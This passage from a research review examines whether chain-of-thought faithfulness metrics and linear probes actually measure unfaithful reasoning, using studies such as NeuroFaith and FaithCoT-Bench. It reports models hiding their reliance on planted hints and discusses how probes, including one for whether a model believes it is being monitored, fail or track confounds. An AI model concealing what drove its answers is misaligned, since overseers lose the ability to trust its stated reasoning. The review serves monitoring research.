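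On one set of logic questions with Llama-3.1-8B, this measure's correlation with older ones was about 0.10 for tests that edit the chain of thought, 0.25 for a test that makes the model unlearn its reasoning steps, and 0.30 for a measure that compares traced internal computation with the written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues expected low correlations because the methods examine different things, and they conclude that their measure adds information. But random numbers would also correlate weakly with the other measures. Their measure isn't just noise, though, because they show that removing the shared features usually lowers the answer's probability much more than removing other active features does. This is evidence that the shared features matter to the answer, but it doesn't show that the chain describes the model's reasoning accurately.

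Scores from a single method agree much better. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same intervention on a model correlate at 0.67 or more. All three use the same altered outputs, so any quirk of those outputs can affect all three scores. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether faithfulness metrics agree by training models to score higher on one metric and checking whether their scores on others rise too. For each question, they sample several chains of thought, score them with the chosen metric, and train the model towards the highest-scoring chains.

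Training on one of four chain-editing metrics raised the score on another in 96 of 144 combinations of metric, model, dataset and training method (67%). If the metrics were unrelated, one might expect about half. Training on a chain-editing metric raised the unlearning score more often, in 40 of 48 cases (83%), whereas shared method variance would make chain-editing metrics improve each other more often. Training on the unlearning score raised scores on the four chain-editing metrics and CC-SHAP, which does not edit the chain, in 47 of 55 cases (85%).

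This is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of test have something in common, although training can also change two separate properties at once. It is of little help in judging the labels that most probes use, because Sun and colleagues left out hint tests. They did so because the results depend so much on how one identifies an acknowledgement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares its metrics with hint acknowledgement in two models. Every metric distinguished the models, but one metric ranked them in the wrong order.

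### Explanations whose faithfulness is known

When two metrics disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this by editing the facts a model relies on, so that they know in advance which of two explanations should be more faithful.

Suppose the question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" They edit one copy of a model so that Rihanna is a researcher, and another so that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer No, for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. They give a metric both explanations, along with the copy in which she is a researcher, and check which explanation scores higher. A metric's diagnosticity is:

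D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Guessing gives 0.5 if there are no ties. Seven metrics were tested on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four tasks (fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step questions). No metric was significantly above 0.5 for both models on every task, and on the multi-step questions none was significantly above 0.5 for either model. The most reliable metric, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the chain is paraphrased, was significantly above 0.5 in five of eight measurements.

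The main experiments make each edit by putting the new fact in the prompt, and use explanations written to match the edits. The researchers also tried editing Qwen's weights, and separately tried explanations that Qwen wrote itself. The fact-checking results show how much these choices matter:

| Metric | Qwen, main set-up | Gemma, main set-up | Qwen, edited weights | Qwen, its own explanations |
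|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Replace the chain with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase the chain | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Compare input contributions (CC-SHAP) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Replacing the chain with dots works well for Qwen in the main set-up, but for Gemma it usually favours the unfaithful explanation. The metric loses its advantage with edited weights or Qwen's own explanations. This may be because the faithful explanation in the main set-up repeats a fact from the prompt, so a metric can do well by responding to the repetition.

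Zaman and Srivastava report that the choice of explanations makes little difference, because the metrics' fact-checking scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.90. But that correlation depends almost entirely on two yes-or-no metrics that score close to zero in both conditions. The correlation among the other six scores is about −0.4. Six scores are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they do not support a strong positive one.

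The near-zero scores are misleading because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same score, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. On fact-checking, the metric that replaces the chain with dots scores 0.82 when it measures the change in probability, but 0.008 when it records only whether the answer changed. The paper concludes that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. They probably are, but counting each tie as half a success, as AUROC does, would make the difference much smaller.

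The edits also have to work. To check them, the researchers compared how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, since the faithful one should be more predictable. The faithful explanation was nearly always more predictable on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so CC-SHAP's results on analogies (0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen) can't be taken as evidence about the metric.

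### How NeuroFaith labels an explanation

Bhan and colleagues' NeuroFaith gives an example of two measures disagreeing. A model correctly answered that the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse is William Chomsky, but its explanation said that her husband is Morris Halle. Her husband was Noam Chomsky, and Halle was his colleague. A test that had inserted "the spouse of" into the question would count this explanation as faithful, because it mentions a spouse. NeuroFaith labels it unfaithful, because the model's activations represented Noam Chomsky and not Morris Halle.

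For two-step questions like this one, Bhan and colleagues first have another model, Qwen3-32B, extract the intermediate entity that the explanation names. They then take activations from several early and middle layers, at the last token of the entity in the question. Patchscopes, a tool for interpreting activations, inserts each one into a new prompt that asks "What is the following?", and the model writes a description. The explanation scores 1 if the named entity appears in any description and 0 otherwise. Using Phi-4 as the extractor instead gave faithfulness scores that correlated at 0.87 to 0.91 with the originals.

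The classification tasks use news articles (AGNews) and contract clauses (Ledgar), with a fixed list of concepts for each. The direction for a concept is the average activation for texts that contain it minus the average for texts that don't. The researchers subtract λ times this direction from the activations, increasing λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fit a line:

p(answer) = β₀ + β₁λ

A concept counts as important if β₁ is positive and statistically significant, and the explanation's score is the share of its concepts that are important. The positive sign is probably a mistake, because removing a concept that supports the answer should lower the probability and make β₁ negative. The significance test is also lenient, because the 11 points come from a smooth, nearly noiseless change, so even a tiny effect can be significant.

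Bhan and colleagues also test NeuroFaith's labels against model behavior, by supplying the correct intermediate entity for two-step questions the model got wrong. If a faithful explanation names the wrong entity, the first step probably failed, so supplying the right one should help. It should help less when the explanation already names the right entity. If the labels are valid, this difference should be larger among explanations NeuroFaith labels faithful than among those it labels unfaithful.

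The paper reports three tests on three sizes of Gemma-2: this one, a similar one for the second step, and one for correct answers. The results went in the predicted direction in eight of nine cases. On a smaller set of 352 questions, NeuroFaith did better than the rival measures in six of nine comparisons. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, but evidence of this kind could make one measure more trustworthy than its rivals.

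### The faithfulness probe and its directions

To build a probe, Bhan and colleagues feed the model the question, its answer and its explanation, and record the final token's activation in every layer. For classification tasks they keep only explanations that score exactly 0 or 1, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice. The probe's direction in each layer is the average activation for faithful explanations minus the average for unfaithful ones. Each layer after the fifth votes on the label.

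The probe's F1 ranges from 61.1% to 74.5% across models and tasks. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common the positive class is. About 64.5% of Gemma-2-27B's explanations on the two-step questions are faithful by NeuroFaith's labels. If "faithful" is the positive class and the test data have the same balance, labelling every explanation faithful would give an F1 of 78%. A probe with an F1 in the reported range therefore isn't necessarily better than this baseline.

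The directions are more informative about convergence. The researchers compared them with directions that other groups had published for hallucination and deceptiveness, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. These are the results for Gemma-2-27B, with the layer in brackets:

| | AGNews faithfulness | Ledgar faithfulness | Two-step faithfulness |
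|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgar faithfulness | 0.49 (22) | | |
| Two-step faithfulness | 0.28 (43) | −0.37 (18) | |
| Hallucination | −0.32 (22) | −0.38 (19) | −0.28 (22) |
| Deceptiveness | −0.19 (28) | 0.21 (18) | −0.20 (40) |

This comparison is part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix in which the tasks are the methods. Faithfulness directions from different tasks should therefore be more similar to one another than to hallucination directions. The sign of the similarity to hallucination is ignored, because faithfulness and hallucination are expected to point in opposite directions.

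Only one of the three pairs, AGNews and Ledgar, meets that standard. Their directions have a similarity of 0.49, higher than their similarities with the hallucination direction (0.32 and 0.38). AGNews and the two-step task have a similarity of 0.28, which is no higher than either direction's similarity with hallucination. Ledgar and the two-step task have a negative similarity, so a probe trained on one would tend to reverse the labels on the other.

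AGNews and Ledgar, the successful pair, are also the only pair that shares a labelling method. Both use the test that subtracts concepts, while labels for the two-step task depend on whether an entity can be decoded. Agreement between different methods is therefore 0.28 in one case and −0.37 in the other.

Each figure is the most extreme value over the layers where the probes work reasonably well, so all of them are inflated, and they come from different layers. A fair comparison would use a single layer. The table allows only a partial one, at layer 22, where the similarity with hallucination is −0.32 for AGNews and −0.28 for the two-step task. The similarity between those two tasks can't exceed 0.28 at that layer, because 0.28 is its maximum over all the layers. So this pair fails the comparison at layer 22 as well.

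Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to whether two probes give similar scores. For directions u and v, the correlation between the scores is:

r = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If activations vary much more along some directions than others, two probes with a low cosine similarity can still rank explanations alike.

Transfer tests avoid this problem, and for Gemma-2-27B their results agree with the cosine similarities. The AGNews direction detects faithfulness on Ledgar with an F1 of 63.1%, and the two-step direction reaches 61.3% on AGNews but only 36.1% on Ledgar. For the 2B and 9B models, all six transfer scores are between 40.0% and 56.1%.

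Bhan and colleagues read these results more favourably. They describe the faithfulness directions as positively related overall, and take this as a sign of a shared representation across tasks. They also see the negative similarities with hallucination as validation, since a faithful explanation shouldn't misrepresent information. The similarities become more pronounced in larger models, so a common representation might emerge with scale. That is possible, but the evidence comes from two of the three pairs in one model. The positive similarity between Ledgar faithfulness and deceptiveness also goes against their prediction.

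Steering results are similar. On the two-step task, adding the faithfulness direction made 8.7% to 11.1% of unfaithful explanations faithful, depending on the model. Subtracting the hallucination direction did the same for 8.5% to 10.0%, and subtracting the deceptiveness direction for about 4%. If the faithfulness direction represented something distinct from hallucination, one might expect a larger difference between the first two results.

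Among correct answers, steering with the faithfulness direction worked best when the right entity was in the activations but the explanation named a wrong one or none. It fixed 40% to 58% of these cases. When the explanation named the right entity but the tool couldn't decode it, steering fixed at most 2% of cases. Steering may therefore be making explanations more accurate, which NeuroFaith counts as more faithful.

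### What the disagreement could mean

If the labels measure the same thing, the noise in them would have to be severe to explain their low correlations. Wang and colleagues' measure correlates with unlearning at only 0.25. If the two measures differed only by random noise, their reliabilities would have to average about 0.25. Random noise also doesn't produce disagreements as one-sided as the 883 to 2 split on sycophancy, or directions that point opposite ways, although choosing the most extreme layer might produce opposite directions.

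Another possible explanation is that researchers use one name for several constructs. For example, mentioning a hint is different from presenting it as a reason, and representing an entity is different from using it. If so, measures of the same kind of failure should agree across tasks even when measures of different kinds disagree. The similarity of 0.49 between AGNews and Ledgar fits this explanation, as does the mixed transfer between chain-editing metrics in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

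Unfaithfulness could also be specific to each task. Misnaming a film's director and citing an irrelevant contract clause might involve different processes, with no common signal for a probe to learn. Results from the smaller Gemma models support this, because their AGNews directions transfer poorly to Ledgar even though both datasets are labelled the same way.

NeuroFaith's published results can't separate the last two explanations, because the labelling method changes along with the task. Researchers could separate them by applying both methods to the two-step questions. They would check whether "Ingmar Bergman" can be decoded, as they do now, and whether removing the direction for Bergman makes "Sweden" less likely. If the two sets of labels gave different probe directions, the labelling method would be responsible. If the directions matched each other but still differed from Ledgar's,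 the difference would more likely come from the task.

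## A test against human annotations: wrong answers and transfer

The labels described so far came mostly from automatic procedures, but for *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to judge the faithfulness of more than 1,000 chains of thought. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, by Suramya Angdembay, Dikshant Aryal and Nick Rahimi, tests detectors, including linear probes, against those judgements. The main problem it addresses is that a detector might score well on the labels just by detecting wrong answers.

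### How the experts labelled the chains

The benchmark's questions cover logic (LogiQA), algebra (AQuA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio, part of Humanity's Last Exam). Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the chains.

The annotators read the question, the chain and the final answer. They looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness: post-hoc reasoning, where the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen, and spurious reasoning, where the steps don't really connect the question to the answer. Their instructions say that a chain with factual or logical errors can still be faithful, and that the task is "not about whether the final answer is correct".

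The two annotators first labelled every chain independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded any cases they couldn't settle. The final Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, which is very high, but it was measured after they had discussed their differences and removed the hardest cases. Agreement between their initial labels would be a better measure of reliability.

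The annotators' judgements can be debatable. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it never stood for anything. The annotators marked this as unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word borrowed from Greek isn't an acronym, so the conclusion follows fairly well from the earlier steps.

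The documentation for the released data also contained an error. Each chain has a code for whether it is faithful and whether its answer is right, and the documentation had the codes for right and wrong answers the wrong way round. Angdembay and colleagues noticed this by comparing the codes with the stored answers. Anyone who trusted the documentation would have analysed chains with wrong answers as if their answers were right, and vice versa.

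### Knowing only that the answer is wrong

With the codes corrected, the release contains these counts:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 233 | 281 | 45% |
| Correct answer | 107 | 682 | 14% |

So 69% of the unfaithful chains (233 of 340) end in a wrong answer. Suppose a detector knows whether each answer is wrong and nothing else. Over all pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful chain, it does as follows:

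| Unfaithful chain's answer | Faithful chain's answer | Share of pairs | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 48.5% | Right |
| Correct | Wrong | 9.2% | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20.0% | Tie |
| Correct | Correct | 22.3% | Tie |

With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.485 + 0.423/2, or about 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 on the 633 chains from Llama and Qwen for which they had every measure. The best of the purpose-built metrics they tried reached 0.651, and only after they reversed its direction.

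This detector can't be deployed because it needs the answer key, but a probe may be able to detect wrong answers without one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that simple probes, many of them linear, can predict from a reasoning model's activations whether its answer is correct, with an AUROC above 0.9 for one model on competition mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted success on three sets of mathematics questions with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.91, before the model had written anything. A probe trained on all the benchmark's labels could therefore reach about 0.70 by detecting wrong answers, while carrying no information about faithfulness.

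This makes some published scores hard to interpret. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained probes on the same labels without separating right answers from wrong ones. Their probes on Llama's activations at the last token of the chain reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75 on the four question sets, and wrong answers could account for much of that performance.

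The problem predates probe-based detectors. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a measure of how much models depend on their chains of thought. After they corrected the measure for models' bias towards certain answer options, it correlated strongly with accuracy across models (R² = 0.74).

Shen and colleagues describe the association between correctness and faithfulness in their data as weak, with a correlation of 0.286. They also point out that on AQuA, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful chains (26% against 22%). Still, the correlation is large enough to matter when detectors score as low as these do. The counts in their paper imply an AUROC of about 0.64 for predicting unfaithfulness from wrong answers alone.

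Those counts differ from the ones above because the paper describes an earlier version of the data, in which only 52% of unfaithful chains had wrong answers. Between versions, the total rose from 1,183 to 1,303, but the number of unfaithful chains with correct answers fell from 185 to 107. At least 78 chains must have left that group, which is a lot given the high reported agreement on the labels. The 69% figure is best treated as specific to one release.

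The annotators may also have created part of the association. The benchmark's printed examples show the correct answer beside the model's, and Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see which answers were right. Even without an answer key, an expert who spots an algebra mistake may distrust the whole chain. If either happened, some of the 69% reflects how people judge explanations of wrong answers rather than how often those explanations are unfaithful.

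One detector did predict the human annotations better than answer wrongness, with an AUROC of 0.782. The group gave GPT-4o-mini each question and reasoning chain, but not the correct answer, told it that correctness was not the issue, and asked for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. The same scores predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.684, so this judge may have been partly detecting errors.

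### Splitting by correctness

The remedy is to compare wrong answers only with each other, and do the same for correct answers. This keeps only the last two rows of the table of pairs. A detector that tracks only wrongness ties on all of these pairs and scores 0.5, so a higher score must reflect something other than wrongness. That could still be another property that varies among the wrong answers or among the correct ones, such as difficulty.

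If unfaithful reasoning makes a model more likely to go wrong, then wrong answers are partly a consequence of unfaithfulness, and the split discards a real signal along with the false one. That loss is worth accepting when the aim is to judge whether a detector measures more than wrongness.

These are the AUROCs in each half, with the metrics calculated on Llama's and Qwen's chains and the judge's on all four models':

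| Detector | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Shifts in the answer as the chain unfolds, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| How far back steps refer | 0.493 | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

Three metrics do moderately well among correct answers, although the count of unsupported steps mostly reflects chain length. None of the metrics is distinguishable from guessing among wrong answers. A small effect is still possible, because with 270 chains the 95% interval for reversed step removal runs from 0.462 to 0.598. A classifier trained on text features from RoBERTa, an older language model, also failed among wrong answers, scoring 0.446 and 0.474.

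The judge also does worse on wrong answers but stays clearly above chance. Its success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge and the annotators both relied on reading the text and had similar descriptions of what to look for. If the annotators mistook a coherent but false account of the model's reasoning for a true one, the judge would probably make the same mistake, and the two would agree.

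### Why the step-removal metric points the wrong way

The step-removal metric also tests whether the answer depends on the stated steps. It deletes steps from a chain and measures how far the probabilities of the answer options shift. A larger shift counts as more faithful. The benchmark's stored scores have an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389), well below the chance level of 0.5.

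The average scores show where the trouble lies:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |

Chains that the annotators considered faithful and that reached correct answers get by far the lowest scores. Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that the metric measures how strongly an answer depends on the text of its chain. A model that really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is deleted, so its answer barely changes. If the model instead built a rationalisation around a given answer, it has no other way to reach that answer once a step is missing.

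The first half of this account is convincing, and the same problem arose with the square root of 144, where deleting a step left the answer unchanged. The second half is less convincing, because deleting steps from the chain shouldn't change the answer much if the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the chain. The account works best when the answer came from outside, for example from a hint that the experimenter has since removed, but FaithCoT-Bench planted no hints. A simpler possibility is that models have low confidence in their answers to harder questions, which makes those answers easier to change and the chains more likely to look contrived to a reader.

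The group found the same reversal on hint-induced chains, where the metric scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They acknowledge that this evidence is not fully independent. The faithful chains in that experiment all came from questions the model had solved unaided, so one would expect their answers to survive deletions.

The result shows that step removal and expert judgement disagree systematically, but not that the experts are right.

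### Probes within each half

For the probes, the group fed each finished chain back into the model that wrote it and recorded the activation at the final token. They could do this only for Llama and Qwen, because the other two models' weights are not public. The p-values below come from permutation tests, which shuffle the labels, and are corrected for the search over layers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
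|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers:** number of chains | 144 | 126 |
| AUROC at the best layer | 0.709 | 0.616 |
| p-value | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.32 |
| AUROC with the layer chosen on training data | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| **Correct answers:** number of chains (unfaithful) | 163 (26) | 200 (48) |
| AUROC at the best layer | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| p-value | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The result for Llama's wrong answers is the most interesting because correctness can't explain it, and neither the metrics nor the text classifier could separate these chains. The probe also generalized to question sets left out of its training, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.71. On the same 144 chains, its scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's (0.05), and averaging the two gave an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.599 for the judge alone. So the probe detects something related to the experts' labels that the judge misses, though the effect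 is modest and comes from one model.

Llama's 0.759 on correct answers is the highest figure in the table but isn't statistically significant. The permutation test used a more conservative version of the score, which was 0.679, and there were only 26 unfaithful chains. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.70 with 26 positives and 137 negatives has a margin of error of about ±0.12, before allowing for the choice of layer.

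The table is thin evidence that Llama encodes one kind of unfaithfulness and Qwen the other. On correct answers, Llama's best-layer score is higher than Qwen's. On wrong answers, the gap between 0.709 and 0.616 is only about one and a half standard errors on a rough calculation. The difference between two results isn't necessarily significant just because one is significant and the other isn't. The group rightly calls Qwen's result "not detected" rather than "absent".

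### No transfer detected

If unfaithfulness were a single property with a single direction in activation space, a probe trained on wrong answers should work on correct ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested this in both directions, averaging over all layers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | 0.522 (p = 0.46) | 0.574 (p = 0.15) |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | 0.529 (p = 0.56) | 0.546 (p = 0.19) |

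None of these is distinguishable from 0.5. The group thinks the results best fit the hypothesis that unfaithful errors and post-hoc rationalisation are different phenomena, but does not claim to have established this.

These numbers could also have more mundane explanations. Averaging over layers includes layers where even the original probe may not work, so these figures should be lower than the best-layer scores above. The samples are also too small to rule out useful transfer. With a margin of roughly ±0.12, Llama's 0.522 is compatible with a true value of 0.64, which is close to what its probe for wrong answers achieves on its own task. For transfer the other way, a probe trained on 26 unfaithful examples may have learned a poor direction.

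The annotators could also have caused the failure. They may look for a faulty step in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and for signs that the model had the answer before it began reasoning when the answer is correct. Probes trained on the two sets of labels would then differ because the annotators applied two standards, regardless of what the models did. Even if the property were the same for right and wrong answers, a model could encode it along a different direction in each case.

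To claim that the constructs differ, researchers would need both a probe that works reliably in each half and transfer scores precise enough to rule out a moderate effect. About 180 unfaithful and 180 faithful chains in the test half would narrow the margin of error to around ±0.06, but the two models have only 221 unfaithful chains between them.

### Two ways to manufacture unfaithful chains

Because human labels are scarce, researchers usually make examples artificially. Angdembay and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Both use mathematics questions, and every chain ends in a correct answer.

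In the first, instructed rationalisation, the model either solves a problem normally or receives the correct answer and a request for a convincing derivation. The group removed the instruction before recording activations. Across seven open models, probes distinguished the two kinds of chain with held-out AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81, and the permutation test was significant every time. Classifiers that used only surface features of the text scored 0.47 to 0.67.

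The second method uses the hint test. The faithful examples are questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. When the model gets a question wrong, the researchers ask it again and add "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B is correct. The unfaithful examples are the cases where the model then switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. There were 185 of these for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

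Probes detected these flips well, but so did some simpler classifiers:

| Classifier | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question and chain | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |

A probe given only the question, without the explanation, still scores above chance because the flips come from questions the model got wrong at first and the faithful chains come from questions it got right. The full probe beats the best alternative by about 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. These margins are a fairer measure of what the chain's activations add than the full probe's margin over chance.

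Many of the flips may not be due to the hint. When the researchers asked Llama the flipped questions once more without a hint, it solved 59% of them. On those questions, Llama's first answer may have been wrong by chance, and it may have reached the second without relying on the hint. Only 47 of Llama's 185 flips came from questions that it also failed on two further attempts. Probes did better on this stricter set, with an AUROC of 0.818, which the researchers attribute to cleaner labels. But questions that a model fails three times are also harder, so the difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions will have grown.

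### Which manufactured examples resemble the annotated ones

A probe trained on manufactured examples is useful only if it also detects unfaithfulness that nobody manufactured. The group therefore tested both kinds of probe on the human labels. These are averages over layers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalisation | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed rationalisation | Correct answers | 0.557 (p = 0.12) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |
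| Hint-induced flips | Wrong answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.74) |
| Hint-induced flips | Correct answers | 0.555 (p = 0.11) | 0.425 (p = 0.93) |

Probes could detect instructed rationalisation in all seven models, but probes trained on it show no significant transfer to either annotated half. A model that writes a derivation on request is doing what the user asked, so the probes may have learned to recognise the style of an assignment.

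The flips do better, but only for Llama and only on wrong answers. This was one of two prespecified tests, and the result remains significant after correcting for both (p = 0.034). With flips on LogiQA questions instead of mathematics, Llama's probes no longer transferred, while Qwen's reached 0.553 on wrong answers (p = 0.046). The Qwen result is weak evidence because it came from an exploratory test with no correction for multiple comparisons. It does suggest that Qwen's activations may separate faithful from unfaithful errors, despite the earlier null result.

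Two controls make Llama's transfer more convincing. The question-only probe, trained on the same flips, scored 0.413 on the annotated wrong answers, so question difficulty probably isn't what carried over. The text classifier scored 0.476. However, a model's uncertainty might appear only as it works through a problem, and the question-only probe would miss it because it uses activations recorded after the question alone.

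The flips all end in correct answers, so it is odd that they resemble unfaithful chains with wrong ones. The group suggests that in both cases the written reasoning didn't produce the answer the model would have reached by itself, though this is a guess for the annotated chains. The resemblance may also be less odd than it looks, because the transfer scores of 0.616 and 0.555 are close and the lower one is based on those 26 unfaithful chains.

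Success at transfer needs the same caution as failure. A score of 0.616 shows that flips and annotated errors share something a linear probe can detect, but not that it is unfaithfulness. The comparison is still useful to anyone building a training set, because it shows that the examples that were cleanest and easiest to produce were a poor substitute for the ones experts had labelled.

### What a recomputed activation can contain

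The group ran all of these models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Compression measurably changes activations. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which used a different compression method, linear classifiers could tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model apart almost perfectly from their activations. Every chain went through the same compression, so compression can't by itself separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones, but it could hide or weaken a signal that exists in the uncompressed model.

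Recomputing the activations matters more, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has been given. When researchers feed a hinted chain back without the hint, the hint can affect the activations only through the words of the chain. The resulting probe in effect classifies the text, using the model's representation of it. It might detect a step that the model would not have predicted. That could be a useful signal, but it isn't a leftover trace of the model using the hint, which is what researchers originally looked inside the model to find.

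The text classifier's failure doesn't show that the signal is missing from the text, because RoBERTa is weak at mathematics, and Angdembay and colleagues note that they did not train a stronger classifier on the same labels. A better test is to probe a model that didn't write the chains as it processes them. Wang, He and colleagues did this with the FaithCoT-Bench chains. Their last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.65 over the four question sets on Llama, which wrote some of the chains, and 0.63 on Qwen3-4B, which wrote none of them. Either set of probes could be detecting wrong answers, but because the scores are so close, most of what the probes detect is probably in the text.

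## Topic, length, confidence and other rival explanations

Evaluating a probe separately on right and wrong answers removes correctness as a rival explanation for its score. Topic, length, confidence, the presence of a hint and compliance with instructions can still vary within each group, and any of them could produce a high AUROC.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which applies Campbell and Fiske's ideas to probes for concepts such as sentiment, has a small example of why accuracy can't rule such rivals out. Adapted to unfaithfulness, let T be 1 if an explanation is unfaithful, let N be 1 if the model was unsure of its answer, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then compare two scores:

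s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

The second score, s₂, is 0 or α for faithful explanations and 1 or 1 + α for unfaithful ones. Every unfaithful explanation therefore outranks every faithful one, and both scores have an AUROC of 1.0. But among faithful explanations alone, s₂ is higher when the model was unsure, while s₁ doesn't change. A practical definition is therefore that a probe has discriminant validity if its score doesn't depend on confidence once unfaithfulness is held fixed. The score may still correlate with confidence overall, because unfaithfulness itself may.

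### How rivals get into the labels

Models probably follow hints more readily on subjects they know poorly, so the flips may contain more law questions and less arithmetic than the faithful cases. A probe that detected legal questions would then score above chance, even on new questions, because an ordinary split puts law in both the training and the test data. Holding out whole subjects would expose this problem, and Angdembay and colleagues' probe for Llama's wrong answers passed such a test. But difficulty varies within every subject, so a probe that detected difficulty could still pass. The question-only probe they also used is a better check for difficulty.

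Length could correlate with the label in either direction. A model might write more when it has to reconcile its own answer with a hint, or less when the hint is enough to decide the answer. A classifier given only the token count shows how much of the probe's score could be due to length. If that classifier does well, researchers can compare explanations of similar length. Cutting every chain of thought to the same length is a worse solution, because it removes the conclusion from some chains and not others.

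Confidence is harder to control for, because hints more easily change low-confidence answers. Researchers can estimate confidence by asking each question many times without a hint. They then need one group of explanations where a strong hint changed a confident answer but the explanation didn't acknowledge it, and another where confidence was low and the explanation openly acknowledged relying on the hint. A probe that mostly detects low confidence would wrongly rank the second group as less faithful than the first.

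When only the unfaithful cases contain a hint, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the hint. A way to check is to delete the suspect text and score the cases again. One developer did this with a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the developer removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random span of the same length barely changed the AUROC. The developer concluded that the probe had tracked the prompt's text rather than the model's beliefs.

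The fall to 0.50 doesn't show that the probe detected the tag rather than the model's belief about being monitored. The model used the tag to tell whether it was being monitored, so removing the tag should have removed the belief too, and even a perfect probe for the belief would have fallen to 0.50. Deleting a hint has the same weakness, because the hint is both a piece of text and the cause of the unfaithfulness. A more informative test would keep the tag and reverse its meaning, or convey the same information in other words. For hints, researchers could keep the hint and add cases where the model ignored it. A probe that detects only the hint's presence would give those cases high scores as well.

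Compliance can be confounded with unfaithfulness in the labels because a model that adopts a user's suggestion is going along with the user. In Angdembay and colleagues' instructed rationalisation, unfaithfulness always coincides with compliance, since every unfaithful chain comes from a model that followed an instruction to justify a given answer. Researchers could reverse this link by telling the model to name anything in the prompt that affected its answer. A model that switched to the user's suggestion without acknowledging it would then be disobeying an instruction.

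Matched pairs can control for several rival explanations at once. When a model answers the same hinted prompt many times, some chains of thought will acknowledge the hint and others won't. The two groups share a topic, question and hint, though they may still differ in length or style. A stricter version could use Zaman and Srivastava's edited models. In one copy of the model, Rihanna has been made a researcher, and in the other, a lawyer. Pairing each copy with each of the two model explanations gives four cases, two faithful and two unfaithful. Each explanation and each copy appears once in each class, so neither the wording nor the edit alone predicts the label, and a probe would have to respond to the combination to succeed.

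### What control tasks can rule out

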